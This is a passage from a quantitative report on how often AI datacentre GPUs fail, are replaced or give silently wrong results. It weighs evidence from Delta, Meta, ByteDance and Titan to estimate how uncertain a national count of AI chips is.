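At Delta's H100 rate, the Llama 3 run would have had about 20 replacements (2,424 × 0.82%), or 72 at the upper end of the 95% interval. If replacements rose in proportion to use and Meta's GPUs were always busy, the estimate would be 49 and the upper end 176. Delta's data therefore make 148 replacements unlikely, but don't rule them out under those two assumptions.

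Meta's "Faulty GPU" count is not a reliable count of replacements because the category does not match the chips operators replace. Delta replaced two H100s, both for memory failures, which Meta lists separately under HBM. Counting only "Faulty GPU" events could have missed both. The GPU that Lablup replaced raised no error code. The same GPU may also be involved in more than one interruption.

Including the memory interruptions would not solve the problem. Delta's H100s had uncorrectable memory errors at 9.9% per GPU-year (24 ÷ 243.2), about three times the 3.0% rate of HBM interruptions in the Llama 3 run, but engineers replaced only one H100 for every 12 such errors.

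Meta's later run on about 32,000 GPUs had a rate of 0.8% for faulty GPU compute, almost the same as Delta's H100 replacement rate. This is probably a coincidence, because Meta counted interruptions from one kind of fault, while Delta counted GPUs that engineers had replaced.

### Where removed GPUs go

Cui and colleagues do not report what happened to the six GPUs after they were removed. If a vendor repaired half of all GPUs removed this way, the permanent loss rate would be 0.18% a year for A100s and 0.41% for H100s. If the vendor could repair none, the loss rate would equal the replacement rate.

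Nvidia's pre-return tests should show that some GPUs are healthy, especially those with poor connections. A loose connection to the motherboard often causes a GPU to fall off the bus, an error that Delta's A100s had ten times. Reseating the card may fix it. An operator in a hurry might replace the GPU first, test it later, and keep it as a spare if it passes.

A failed accelerator can also be left in place. Li and colleagues describe a system at the Chinese company Huawei that grades faults in its Ascend accelerators on six levels. Faults at the lowest level need no action, and at the highest level the software isolates the chip completely. The other chips take over its work, and the isolated chip may never rejoin the cluster. It remains in the machine, so a count by serial number would still include it even though jobs can't use it.

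Repairs outside the vendor's network are harder to track. Someone who obtained export-controlled GPUs illegally has good reason not to return them to Nvidia, since a return could reveal where the GPUs are. If replacements are expensive or unavailable, even a costly local repair may be worthwhile. A workshop could replace a damaged connector or power component, or use parts from several broken units to restore one. Faulty HBM would be much harder to replace because it shares a package with the processor.

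Suppose operators in such a country remove 1,000 GPUs and report them all as scrapped, but workshops then repair 300. The country has lost 700 accelerators, while its records show a loss of 1,000. This can happen even if the operators reported honestly when they removed the GPUs. To correct the records, an inspector would have to see the broken units before they are destroyed, or identify the 300 repaired GPUs by serial number when they return to service.

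## How often do accelerators give wrong results without an error signal?

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 GPUs that caused silent data corruption (SDC), or wrong results without an error signal, in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. That is 0.33% per GPU-year (calculated), close to the rate at which Delta replaced its A100s for any reason. Some of these GPUs calculate correctly almost all the time, so an operator may retire a chip that could still do useful work.

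### Why error-correcting memory misses it

Error-correcting memory protects numbers only while it stores them. If a faulty circuit multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 13, the memory stores 13 with valid check bits and reports no error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) adds that check bits can miss three or more flipped bits, and that some communication paths have no protection.

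*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) attributes lasting defects in chips to manufacturing flaws that tests missed, weak structures that fail early in use, and wear. A defect may hold a wire permanently at 0 or 1 (a stuck-at fault) or only slow a circuit.

Each circuit in a processor has to finish its step before the next clock tick. A circuit with a small delay may finish in time most of the time but miss the tick when the voltage dips or the clock speeds up. The next circuit then picks up the wrong value.

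Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a defective GPU. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. In another ByteDance study, *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in memory error counts, clock speeds or temperature limits that would identify the defective GPUs.

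### One-off upsets and recurring defects

A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a healthy chip, but the chip then works normally again, so the operator has no reason to remove it. A defective chip keeps producing errors, and defects appear to cause most of the silent data corruption that operators find. Lei and colleagues recorded 18 incidents and traced all of them to GPUs with lasting faults.

A defective accelerator may keep giving wrong results, but only rarely. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* reports a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking for accelerators already known to be defective, which works out to one every 1,092 hours, or about eight a year. For defective CPUs, the median was 820,000, or one every 1,220 hours. These rates cover only defective chips, so they don't show how many chips are defective.

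The errors can also be hard to reproduce. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs that started from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped in four of the last six at different points in training. Across the GPUs they studied, the share of replays that reproduced the error ranged from one in 100 million to all of them.

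### How many chips are defective?

Operators first documented these silent errors in CPUs. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* describes a simple calculation at Meta that wrongly returned zero, which caused rows to go missing from a database. When engineers turned that case into a test, more machines failed it, according to Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021). Google published its own study of CPUs in 2021, and Alibaba did so in 2023. All three companies linked the errors to defects in particular devices, which gave wrong results at certain temperatures or levels of use.

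Meta's best-known estimate is about one fault per thousand devices. Meta contrasts this with one per million for bit flips like those caused by cosmic rays, and attributes the higher figure to denser circuits in accelerators. But VentureBeat gives the same one in a thousand for Meta's silicon devices in general, so the figure may not be a separate measurement of accelerators. The estimate implies about 100 defective chips among 100,000 accelerators, but neither source gives an observation period, so we can't tell how many become defective each year.

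Google estimated that training Gemini involved one silent data corruption (SDC) event every week or two, or 26 to 52 a year, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). This figure counts events, and one bad TPU could cause several of them.

| Source | Unit | Count | Rate per accelerator-year (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Gemini training | Events | One every week or two | Unknown, because Google did not give the number of TPUs |
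| Meta, Llama 3 run | Interruptions | 6 | 0.2% |
| Meta, run on about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions, including other numerical errors | 37 | 0.6% |
| Same run | Servers | 7 | 0.11%, if each had one bad GPU |
| Lei and colleagues, ByteDance | Incidents | 18 | 0.45% |
| Lei and colleagues, ByteDance | GPUs | 13 | 0.33% |

ByteDance's 35,000,000 GPU-hours equal 3,995 GPU-years (35,000,000 ÷ 8,760). With 13 defective GPUs, the rate is 0.33% per GPU-year (13 ÷ 3,995), with a 95% interval of 0.17% to 0.56%. This is three times the rate for Meta's seven servers. Different methods of detecting SDC may explain much of the gap, since ByteDance's software checked calculations throughout training, while Meta counted only errors that interrupted the job.

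ByteDance's rate also suggests that an operator that searches thoroughly for silent data corruption (SDC) would replace GPUs more often than Delta did. None of Delta's six replacements was for wrong arithmetic. At ByteDance's rate, Delta would have had about four more defective GPUs (1,342 GPU-years × 0.33%, calculated).

Zheng and colleagues mention a much larger number from ByteDance, 6,096 "implicit errors" in three months, when discussing how common silent data corruption is. These errors are the job hangs, slowdowns and invalid results in ByteRobust's incident log, and most probably had other causes.

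Zheng and colleagues also studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters, but did not publish the size of the fleet. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the defects. Another 40% appeared around a year after deployment, which the researchers attribute to ageing. Some of those GPUs may instead have had a defect from the start that no earlier job triggered.

### Training on faulty nodes

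Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption (SDC) and paired each with a healthy node. Both nodes in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with every calculation in the same order, so any difference between their results came from the faulty hardware. They compared whole nodes and did not report how many accelerators in each faulty node were defective.

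In the first experiment, the researchers compared the output of each part of the model on a faulty node with the correct output, then overwrote the faulty node's values so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 nodes produced errors. On the worst node, an average of 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while on another, fewer than one in 100 trillion were wrong.

Next, they let errors build up within a single training step and measured the effect on the gradients, the numbers that determine how the model's parameters change. Even on the worst node, the error was at most 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

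In the last experiment, the errors built up over a whole training period. The parameters on every faulty node diverged from those on the healthy one, but the loss stayed almost identical, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the errors.

The researchers also fine-tuned the Mistral 7B model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's. But on one faulty node, the loss jumped near the end of training on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 91% for the healthy node's. The same node's models scored close to the healthy node's on a mathematics test (36.9% vs. 37.2%) and a science test (84.7% vs. 83.8%).

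A faulty node can complete several jobs properly and ruin the next. However, Ma and colleagues tested one node at a time, and they warn that longer training or larger models might reveal failures that their tests did not.

### Simulating a permanent defect

Defective chips are scarce, so Tyagi and colleagues simulated them. They placed stuck-at faults in a detailed design model of Nvidia's H100 and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch 7,664 times on 16 real H100s, using software to reproduce the error patterns as if one of the GPUs were defective.

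Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has 124 million parameters. FP16 and BF16 are 16-bit number formats, and FP8 is an 8-bit format.

| Format | Within 1% of normal (calculated) | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
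| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 runs crashed most often but rarely finished with a damaged model. More FP16 runs finished, and more of those produced damaged models. Some models with near-normal perplexity also did worse on later language tests, so the second column overstates how many were undamaged.

When the simulated defect corrupted 1% of training steps or fewer, the final perplexity was no different from normal. Damage appeared at 5% and above. The median defective accelerator in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes* gave one wrong output per 1,092 hours. If a step takes ten seconds, that is one in about 393,000 steps (calculated), far below 1%. The 57% to 76% figure therefore reflects the mix of defects that Tyagi and colleagues chose to simulate, and shouldn't be read as the share of real defective GPUs that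 are harmless.

### What the wrong numbers look like

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates. Simulating at this level is so slow that they included only two of the GPU's processing units and ran 63 short test programs instead of training a model. The simulations still took more than three million hours of computing.

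The researchers recorded about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and 28,000 in which the GPU detected an error or hung, so 47% of the faults that had a visible effect were silent (calculated). Of 600 million wrong values, 51% were zeros, 48% were ordinary-looking numbers, and only 1.01% were infinity or "not a number" (NaN), the values that training software commonly checks for.

That check may work better than the 1% figure suggests, because one fault can corrupt thousands of values and a single NaN among them could trigger it. It would still miss any fault that produces only zeros or plausible numbers.

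The study also casts doubt on simulations that flip one bit at a time. In every part of the GPU, less than 40% of the corrupted values had only one flipped bit, whereas Alibaba found 72% to 98% in its CPUs. Tung and colleagues did not train a model, so their results describe the errors that enter training but not the damage those errors cause.

### Faults injected during pretraining

Altenbernd and colleagues measured the damage from silent errors on a single Nvidia L40S GPU. They flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A fault began every 100 training steps on average and lasted one to five steps.

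After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.61 instead of 3.50 for the smallest model, 3.37 instead of 3.25 for the middle one, and 3.34 instead of 3.26 for the largest. Models trained without errors had reached the same losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Errors did the most harm in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients.

The researchers then added software that checked for unusually large parameter updates and repeated any step that produced one. This brought the loss back to normal for all three models and slowed training by about 1%. The test favoured the method, because the simulated fault never recurred when a step was repeated.

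The fault rates were also deliberately high. In a separate test on the smallest model, a fault every ten steps raised the loss from 4.30 to 4.77, but a fault every thousand steps had no measurable effect. If a chip errs a few times a year, the main harm may be the time engineers spend looking for it.

### Finding the chip by repeating the work

The basic way to detect these errors is to run the same calculation on two GPUs and compare the answers. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Engineers therefore fix the order of every operation and reuse the same random choices. Two healthy GPUs will then agree on every bit, and any difference points to a hardware fault. Zheng and colleagues report that working this way changed ByteDance's training speed by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

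Comparing every machine in a large cluster one by one would take too long. ByteRobust narrows the search with two rounds of replay. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23:

1. The system divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines. Each group reruns the job with fewer model layers, and the group containing machines 12 to 15 fails.
2. It then forms six new groups by taking every sixth machine. This time the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails.

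Only machine 13 was in both failing groups, so ByteRobust removes it. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that its fault appears in both rounds. If the fault appears in half of all replays, it will appear in both rounds only a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5, calculated).

Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a fault that appears in only 0.01% of replays would take almost three times as much computing as training the whole model. Their system, SDCHunter, replays the original job with the same data and all the model's layers, because a smaller version may not trigger the fault. It has dealt with 40 incidents at ByteDance.

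### Why a clean test proves little

ByteDance first runs Nvidia's diagnostic tool, Extended Utility Diagnostics, which tests GPUs while they are out of use. Wan and colleagues report that it misses 30% of the GPUs with SDC. Zheng and colleagues say standard stress tests miss over 60% of defective GPUs. The two papers may have covered different tests or different GPUs. Both groups could count only the defective GPUs that someone eventually found, so the true share that tests miss is probably higher.

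Meta had a similar problem with CPUs. Meta (2022) found that tests on machines in production caught 70% of data corruptions within 15 days, but finding the other 30% required a slower testing programme.

Lei and colleagues check matrix multiplications during training by calculating the sum of the results in two ways. Suppose a GPU multiplies 2 by the row (3, 4) and gets (6, 8). The results should add up to 14, which is also 2 × (3 + 4). If the two sums differ by more than rounding can explain, the system repeats the suspicious part of the calculation to confirm the error. The checks slowed training by 0.86% and missed only one case of silent data corruption that other methods later found.

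Ma and colleagues had less success with such checks on their faulty nodes. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that those faults were outside the matrix multiplication circuits. Lei and colleagues sum the results before the GPU rounds them to 16 bits, which makes real errors easier to see, and use other checks for the rest of the model.

A more thorough option is to run every calculation twice. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues reduce the overhead of doing this to between 3% and 14% on up to 32 H200 GPUs, partly by using idle GPU time. Repeating a calculation on the same GPU could still miss a defect that gives the same wrong answer both times.

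### What a defective chip is still worth

In a job on 10,000 GPUs, one bad gradient can spread to every copy of the model. An operator therefore has good reason to remove a GPU that might produce one, even if it does so only a few times a year. The same GPU could run a small model for inference (answering users' requests), where a wrong number would usually spoil one answer at most. It could also train smaller models if their owner is willing to repeat a failed run.

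Some defects affect only certain kinds of arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that had made errors in matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, the 16-bit formats that much AI work uses. One failed only in 32-bit arithmetic and another only in 64-bit, while the other two failed in several formats. A buyer could still get a lot of use from the first two by avoiding the faulty format, although most AI programs do some 32-bit arithmetic.

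Lighter use may also reduce errors. One node in Ma and colleagues' study made errors at every step when it was busy, but very few when the experiment forced it to pause more often.

Software may be able to correct the remaining errors. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a method for models that store their numbers as small integers. The method locates a wrong value, repairs it in place, and records which GPU made the error, so an operator could keep a slightly defective GPU in service and remove it if it got worse.

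Zheng and colleagues found that error rates usually rise once a GPU begins to make silent errors, and that the GPU can eventually fail permanently. One of their GPUs got every 64-bit result wrong and took 50 times as long as normal. Repair is sometimes possible, though. The cloud provider was repairing Ma and colleagues' 15 nodes and returning them to service.

As with a GPU that has failed a row remapping, an honest operator could report one of these GPUs as lost while it still had most of its computing value. A dishonest operator could also report a healthy GPU as lost. In both cases, the inspector would see a chip that starts normally, shows no error codes and may pass Nvidia's tests. The inspector could ask for the saved replay that exposed the fault and run it again on the same GPU. But if the fault appears only once in 100 million replays, even thousands of correct results would not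 show that the operator had lied.

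## Do failure rates change with age, chip generation and use?

Failure rates can change greatly with age. In the early years of Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, about one of its 18,688 GPUs failed each week. When the machine was three and a half years old, 12 were failing each day, 84 times the earlier rate. Heat and heavy use also made failures more likely. The evidence on chip generation is much weaker, because newer generations have also been in use for less time and few operators have tracked the same GPUs for more than two or three years.

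### The bathtub curve

Engineers often draw a fleet's failure rate over time as a bathtub-shaped curve. The rate starts high because some units leave the factory with defects that appear within weeks. It falls to a low, fairly steady level as those units drop out, then rises again as the remaining units wear out.

The Weibull distribution can describe any one of these three phases. It gives the probability that a unit still works at age t:

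S(t) = e^(−(t ÷ λ)^k)

Here λ is the age by which 63% of units have failed, and k is the "shape" parameter. The failure rate falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. With k = 5, doubling a GPU's age multiplies its failure rate by 16 (2^4). Producing a full bathtub curve requires adding at least two Weibull curves together.

Suppose an operator watches 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, starting when they are a year old, and 24 fail permanently. The annualised rate is 1.0% (24 ÷ 2,424 GPU-years). If the rate at age one is 1% a year, the share lost by age five is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 5^k ÷ k), which depends almost entirely on k:

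| Shape k | Failure rate as the GPUs age | Lost by age five (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Falls | 4.4% |
| 1 | Stays constant | 4.9% |
| 2 | Rises steadily | 11.8% |
| 5 | Rises steeply | 99.8% |

The operator can't determine from 54 days of data which row applies. Even with k = 5, about 10 of the 24 failures would come in the first 27 days and 14 in the next 27, and a constant rate could easily produce that split by chance.

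### Early failures and burn-in

Before it entered regular production, Titan completed only 92–93% of a 14-day series of stress tests, short of the required 95%, according to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*. The connectors between its CPUs and GPUs had too much gold, which weakened the solder and led to cracks. Oak Ridge Today reported that workers were re-soldering hundreds of the roughly 20,000 connectors each week.

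Burn-in means running new hardware hard to expose such faults before it enters service. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that several kinds of hardware error had been uncommon on Titan since its initial burn-in.

Like acceptance tests, burn-in keeps some failures out of the published rate, and the effect can be large. In a calculated example, 10,000 new GPUs have a Weibull shape of 0.5, and 2% fail permanently in their first year. About 57 fail in the first 30 days (10,000 × 0.02 × √(30 ÷ 365)) and 143 in the other eleven months. An operator that starts counting after a 30-day burn-in will publish an annual rate of 1.6%. An operator that skips burn-in and counts only the first 54 days will publish an annual rate of 5.2%, even though both have identical GPUs and lose the same number in the year.

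The training-failure rate of Meta's newest AMD GPUs more than halved from its peak. Defective units dropping out could explain the fall, but so could the software fixes and cooling adjustments that engineers make in a system's first months.

Units that fail repeatedly also distort the curve. Titan's engineers removed a GPU only after it had several double-bit errors (two flipped bits in memory), because a healthy GPU can have an occasional one. By then, the GPU could have stopped several jobs. A study of ageing therefore has to follow individual GPUs by serial number. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical analysis of Titan's records, counts only each GPU's first failure, because that failure can trigger later ones.

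### Titan's good years

Each Titan node had one Nvidia K20X GPU. Oak Ridge had expected a failure every 24 hours, or 2.0% per GPU-year (365 failures ÷ 18,688 GPUs). One failure every seven days is 0.28% per GPU-year (52 ÷ 18,688). As Titan entered its third year, project director Buddy Bland said that early fears about running so many GPUs in one machine had proved unfounded, according to The Next Platform's *Lessons Learned on the World’s Largest GPU Supercomputer*.

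Two years at that rate would be about 104 failures in 37,400 GPU-years, which gives a 95% interval of 0.23% to 0.34% a year (calculated). This estimate is far more precise than one based on Delta's six replacements. At the same rate, about 2% of the GPUs would have failed over seven years.

### The resistor

GPU failures began to increase in July 2015. Double-bit errors stopped 47 jobs in the first two months of 2016, compared with 58 in all of 2015. Failures peaked at 12 nodes a day, or 23% per GPU-year (calculated as 12 × 365 ÷ 18,688).

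Investigators eventually found a manufacturing fault on the circuit board that carries the GPU, not in the processor itself. *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* describes how silver sulfide formed on a resistor that lacked protection against sulfur, until the circuit broke and the GPU stopped permanently. This could happen even while the GPU was idle, because a current through the resistor was enough to cause it.

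Technicians could not easily replace the resistor, so they replaced the whole GPU module. Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, and finding or manufacturing enough spares took time. By July 2017 Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 GPUs, or 51% of the machine's total. That averages 11.3% of the GPUs per year over the four and a half years since 2013 (calculated as 9,500 ÷ (18,688 × 4.5)), 40 times the early failure rate.

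A single cheap part could cause this because nearly all the GPUs had the same design and were about the same age, so their resistors corroded at about the same time. Confidence intervals that assume independent failures don't help here, because the 104 early failures gave no information about a fault that had not yet appeared. A company that buys 100,000 identical GPUs today takes the same risk. An inspector who assumed that an honest operator would lose at most 1% of its GPUs a year would have rejected a true report from Oak Ridge, although he could have checked it by examining the removed boards for corroded resistors.

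Titan's job statistics would also have been misleading, because the share of jobs that failed fell from 19.1% in 2015 to 14.6% in 2016, the worst year for failures (calculated from the job counts that Wang and colleagues give). Users had responded to the failures by running smaller jobs, and some reserved a spare node or two so that a job could restart automatically.

Oak Ridge later changed its scheduling software to give the new GPUs to the largest jobs first. Those jobs had accounted for around 55% of the failures from double-bit errors, but their share was 32% in the first three months of 2018. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the new schedule, though changes in the mix of jobs also affect the figure.

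### Hot places in the machine

Each of Titan's 200 cabinets held three stacked "cages" of GPUs, with cold air entering at the bottom. GPUs near the top of a cabinet failed sooner and more often. Nvidia's engineers identified heat as the main influence on which GPUs failed, and used age, position and heat exposure to predict which would fail next.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with a double-bit error and 1,127 lost their connection to the CPU, a total of 21.8%. Both kinds of failure were often signs of the bad resistor, and both had a peak when the GPUs were about three and a half years old.

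The fitted Weibull curve for lost connections is very steep, with a shape of about 5 (1 ÷ 0.20, calculated from the published scale parameter). For double-bit errors, Min and colleagues needed a mixture of two curves. The first, weighted 60%, is also very steep, with a shape of about 7 (1 ÷ 0.14). The second describes much later failures, and its shape is too uncertain to tell whether the failure rate was rising or falling.

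GPUs in the bottom and middle cages lasted longer than those in the top cage, and GPUs in cabinets near a wall did worse than those near open space. The same parts of the room were bad for both kinds of failure. *SSH-Net* applies a neural network to the same records and finds the same order of cages, which confirms the analysis but adds no new evidence about GPUs.

The pattern is less clear within a cage. Min and colleagues found that the GPUs in node position 3 lasted longest, and suggest temperature as the reason. But they also write that positions 2 and 3 are higher than 0 and 1, and the pattern across cages would lead one to expect higher GPUs to fail sooner.

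Failures on Titan also correlated strongly with how the scheduler used each GPU, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a summary of a 2020 study. This is consistent with the finding that idle GPUs could fail too, if work speeds up corrosion by heating the board. That heating would also make the separate effects of work and heat hard to measure. A GPU's position may matter less in a liquid-cooled cluster, such as Delta, than it did in Titan.

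Operators replaced older GPUs more readily in hot places, even without the resistor fault. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) examines monthly records for 14,344 GPU positions on Titan, excluding replacements linked to manufacturing defects. The incentive to replace a GPU grew with age about three times as fast in the hottest cage as in the coolest (0.0183 ÷ 0.0060, calculated). A replacement elsewhere in the cage during the previous month also raised the odds of replacement by about half, other things being equal (e^0.43 = 1.54, calculated). Technicians may have done several jobs on one visit for convenience, in which case the replacement rate partly reflects how the operator organises maintenance.

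### GPUs removed before they failed

Oak Ridge replaced many of the 9,500 GPUs before they failed, choosing those most likely to fail next according to Nvidia's model. Min and colleagues count only 4,220 failures among the older GPUs over Titan's whole life, so more than half of the 9,500 probably had neither kind of failure on record when they were removed, and thousands must still have been working.

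Survival analysis accounts for units that leave a study before they fail. Suppose 100 GPUs start and 10 fail in the first year, so 90% survive. The operator then retires 40 working GPUs, and five of the remaining 50 fail in the second year. The survival rate for that year is also 90%, so the estimate for both years is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Dividing the 15 failures by the original 100 GPUs would suggest that 85% survived, because it counts the retired GPUs as if they had survived the second year.

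The basic method assumes that the 40 retired GPUs would have lasted as long as those that stayed, which was clearly untrue on Titan. Nvidia's model was over 90% accurate at the peak, so most of the GPUs removed in advance were close to failure. Counting them as ordinary survivors overstates the fleet's durability, while counting them all as failures understates it.

### When the unit of repair is a rack

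Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in a single rack through a copper backplane. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on it. The backplane was still unreliable after extensive burn-in, and operators complained about the tools for diagnosing it. Patel and Nishball expected these early problems to ease. They urged Nvidia to demand stricter acceptance tests from the companies that assemble the racks. Such tests would catch more failures before delivery, so fewer would appear in customers' records.

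A backplane fault can stop 72 GPUs without damaging any of them. Meta plans for one rack-level failure every 10,000 hours. If each of these failures took all 72 GPUs out of use, there would be 88 removals from service per 100 GPU-years (8,760 ÷ 10,000, calculated), possibly without any broken GPUs. A technician who swaps one of Meta's two-GPU trays because of one faulty GPU also removes a working one.

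The price of a GB200 rack gives owners a reason to repair it, and few would scrap its 72 GPUs because of a faulty connector. Patel and Nishball put the rack at $3.1 million for a large cloud company, which is about $43,000 per GPU, compared with about $24,000 per GPU for an H100 server at $190,000 (both per-GPU figures are calculated).

Nvidia's engineers offer little to compare these figures with. In the abstract of their talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Hoffman and Smith (2026) write that with more than 10,000 GPUs "a 0.01% failure rate is a daily guarantee". If they mean 0.01% a day, that would be 3.7% a year (0.01% × 365, calculated). But the figure seems to be an illustration of scale rather than a measurement, and at that rate exactly 10,000 GPUs would have a 63% chance of at least one failure in a day, which is not a guarantee. Lablup's count of 17 failures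 on 504 B200 GPUs is small, but it is better evidence because it is a measurement.

The published data don't show whether each generation is more or less reliable than the last. The early failure rate of Titan's K20Xs (0.28%) is hard to compare with Delta's replacement rates for A100s (0.36%) and H100s (0.82%), because failures and replacements are different events and Delta's counts are tiny. The GB200 chip uses more power than the H100 (1,200 watts against 700), but the extra heat won't necessarily shorten its life if the cooling removes it.

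### Do data-centre GPUs last only three years?

A widely repeated claim is that GPUs in AI data centres last one to three years. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced it to a post by an anonymous investor, which Tom's Hardware then reported. The post quotes an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google, who says that after a year or two of constant heavy use, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most." Goedecke suspects that the quotation comes from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews. The estimate is one person's guess and is not based on a count of failed GPUs.

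Delta's records are hard to reconcile with the claim. Delta replaced four of its 448 A100s during 895 days of observation. If 95% were going to fail by age three, with failures clustered around one age as tightly as Titan's lost connections (a Weibull shape parameter of 5), about 300 would have failed in that period (calculated). Delta's GPUs were busy only about half the time, so the comparison is not quite fair to the architect, but doubling the number of replacements to adjust for this gives only eight.

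Goedecke also collects statements from operators. Google has said it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia began making the A100 in 2020, so some of those servers could be more than five years old. However, these company statements describe only hardware that is still running. Google did not say how many TPUs of the same age had failed, and an A100 server can stay in service after technicians have replaced several of its eight GPUs.

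Summit, the successor to Titan, had more than 27,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs and ran from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had bought a second full set of GPUs. This makes another failure on Titan's scale less likely, but it does not rule out losses of a few per cent a year.

Data from Titan give some support to both sides. Goedecke reads a survival rate of over 95% at three years for GPUs in the machine's bottom cage. At six years, it was over 90% for the best node positions and over 60% for the worst. He chose that cage to exclude poorly cooled GPUs, so his figures are better than those for the whole machine. Failures across the whole machine peaked at three and a half years, close to the architect's guess, but faulty resistors caused the peak, not normal wear in the processor.

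### Retired in working order

A company may stop using a GPU long before it breaks. In Goedecke's example, a newer B100 supposedly draws twice the power of an A100 but does five times the work, or 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity. A data centre that can't get more electricity might replace all its A100s, even if they all still work. A company short of money could keep the same GPUs running for years.

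In discussions of AI spending, "lifespan" often means this economic life. Three years might be a reasonable estimate for a rich company that buys every new generation of chips, but that doesn't mean 33% of its chips fail each year.

Oak Ridge also retired Titan for economic reasons. It shut the machine down in August 2019 after seven years, when Titan was still the twelfth-fastest supercomputer in the world, according to Wang and colleagues. HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019) reports that it had 18,688 GPUs at the end. That was the same number as at the start, although about half of the original units had been replaced. In a material balance, switching off the machine would not have changed the country's stock. The GPUs would enter the attrition term, L, only when someone destroyed them, and until then an inspector would need to know where they were.

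## How much uncertainty do failures put in a national count of AI chips?

If a country has one million accelerators and adds none for four years, the published rates imply that between 16,000 and 223,000 of them will fail permanently. The upper figure is almost certainly too high, because it counts every "Faulty GPU" interruption as a dead chip. But Delta's two replacement rates alone give totals about 16,000 apart, nearly as many GPUs as Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

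### One million accelerators over four years

Suppose that all the accelerators are new at the start and that the same share of the survivors, r, fails permanently each year. The number lost after four years is:

losses = 1,000,000 × (1 − (1 − r)^4)

At 0.4% a year, this gives 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.996^4) = 15,904.

| Annual rate | Where the rate comes from | What it measures | Lost after four years (calculated) |
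| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | Delta's A100s | Replacements | 16,000 |
| 0.8% | Delta's H100s | Replacements | 32,000 |
| 3% | Memory (HBM) faults in the Llama 3 run | Interruptions | 115,000 |
| 6.1% | "Faulty GPU" events in the Llama 3 run | Interruptions | 223,000 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 207,000 accelerators, or 12.6 clusters of 16,384. Most of that difference comes from the last two rates, which count interruptions. Without those two rows, the difference is 15,700 accelerators, or 96% of one such cluster.

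The replacement rates could also be too high or too low. If vendors repaired half of the removed GPUs, the loss would fall from 16,000 to about 8,000. If replacements rose in proportion to use, H100s in constant use would have a replacement rate of about 2.0% instead of 0.8%, and the country would lose 78,000 GPUs.

### Why luck hardly matters

If each accelerator fails independently at exactly 0.4% a year, the number of failures over four years will have a standard deviation of about 126 (√15,904) and will be within 250 of the expected number 95% of the time. An inspector who knew the true rate could therefore predict the country's losses accurately.

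The inspector doesn't know the true rate, and chance has a much larger effect on the estimate of it because Delta replaced only four A100s. The 95% interval for Delta's A100 rate is 0.10% to 0.93% a year, or 4,000 to 37,000 losses among the million. For the H100s, with two replacements, the range is 4,000 to 114,000 losses.

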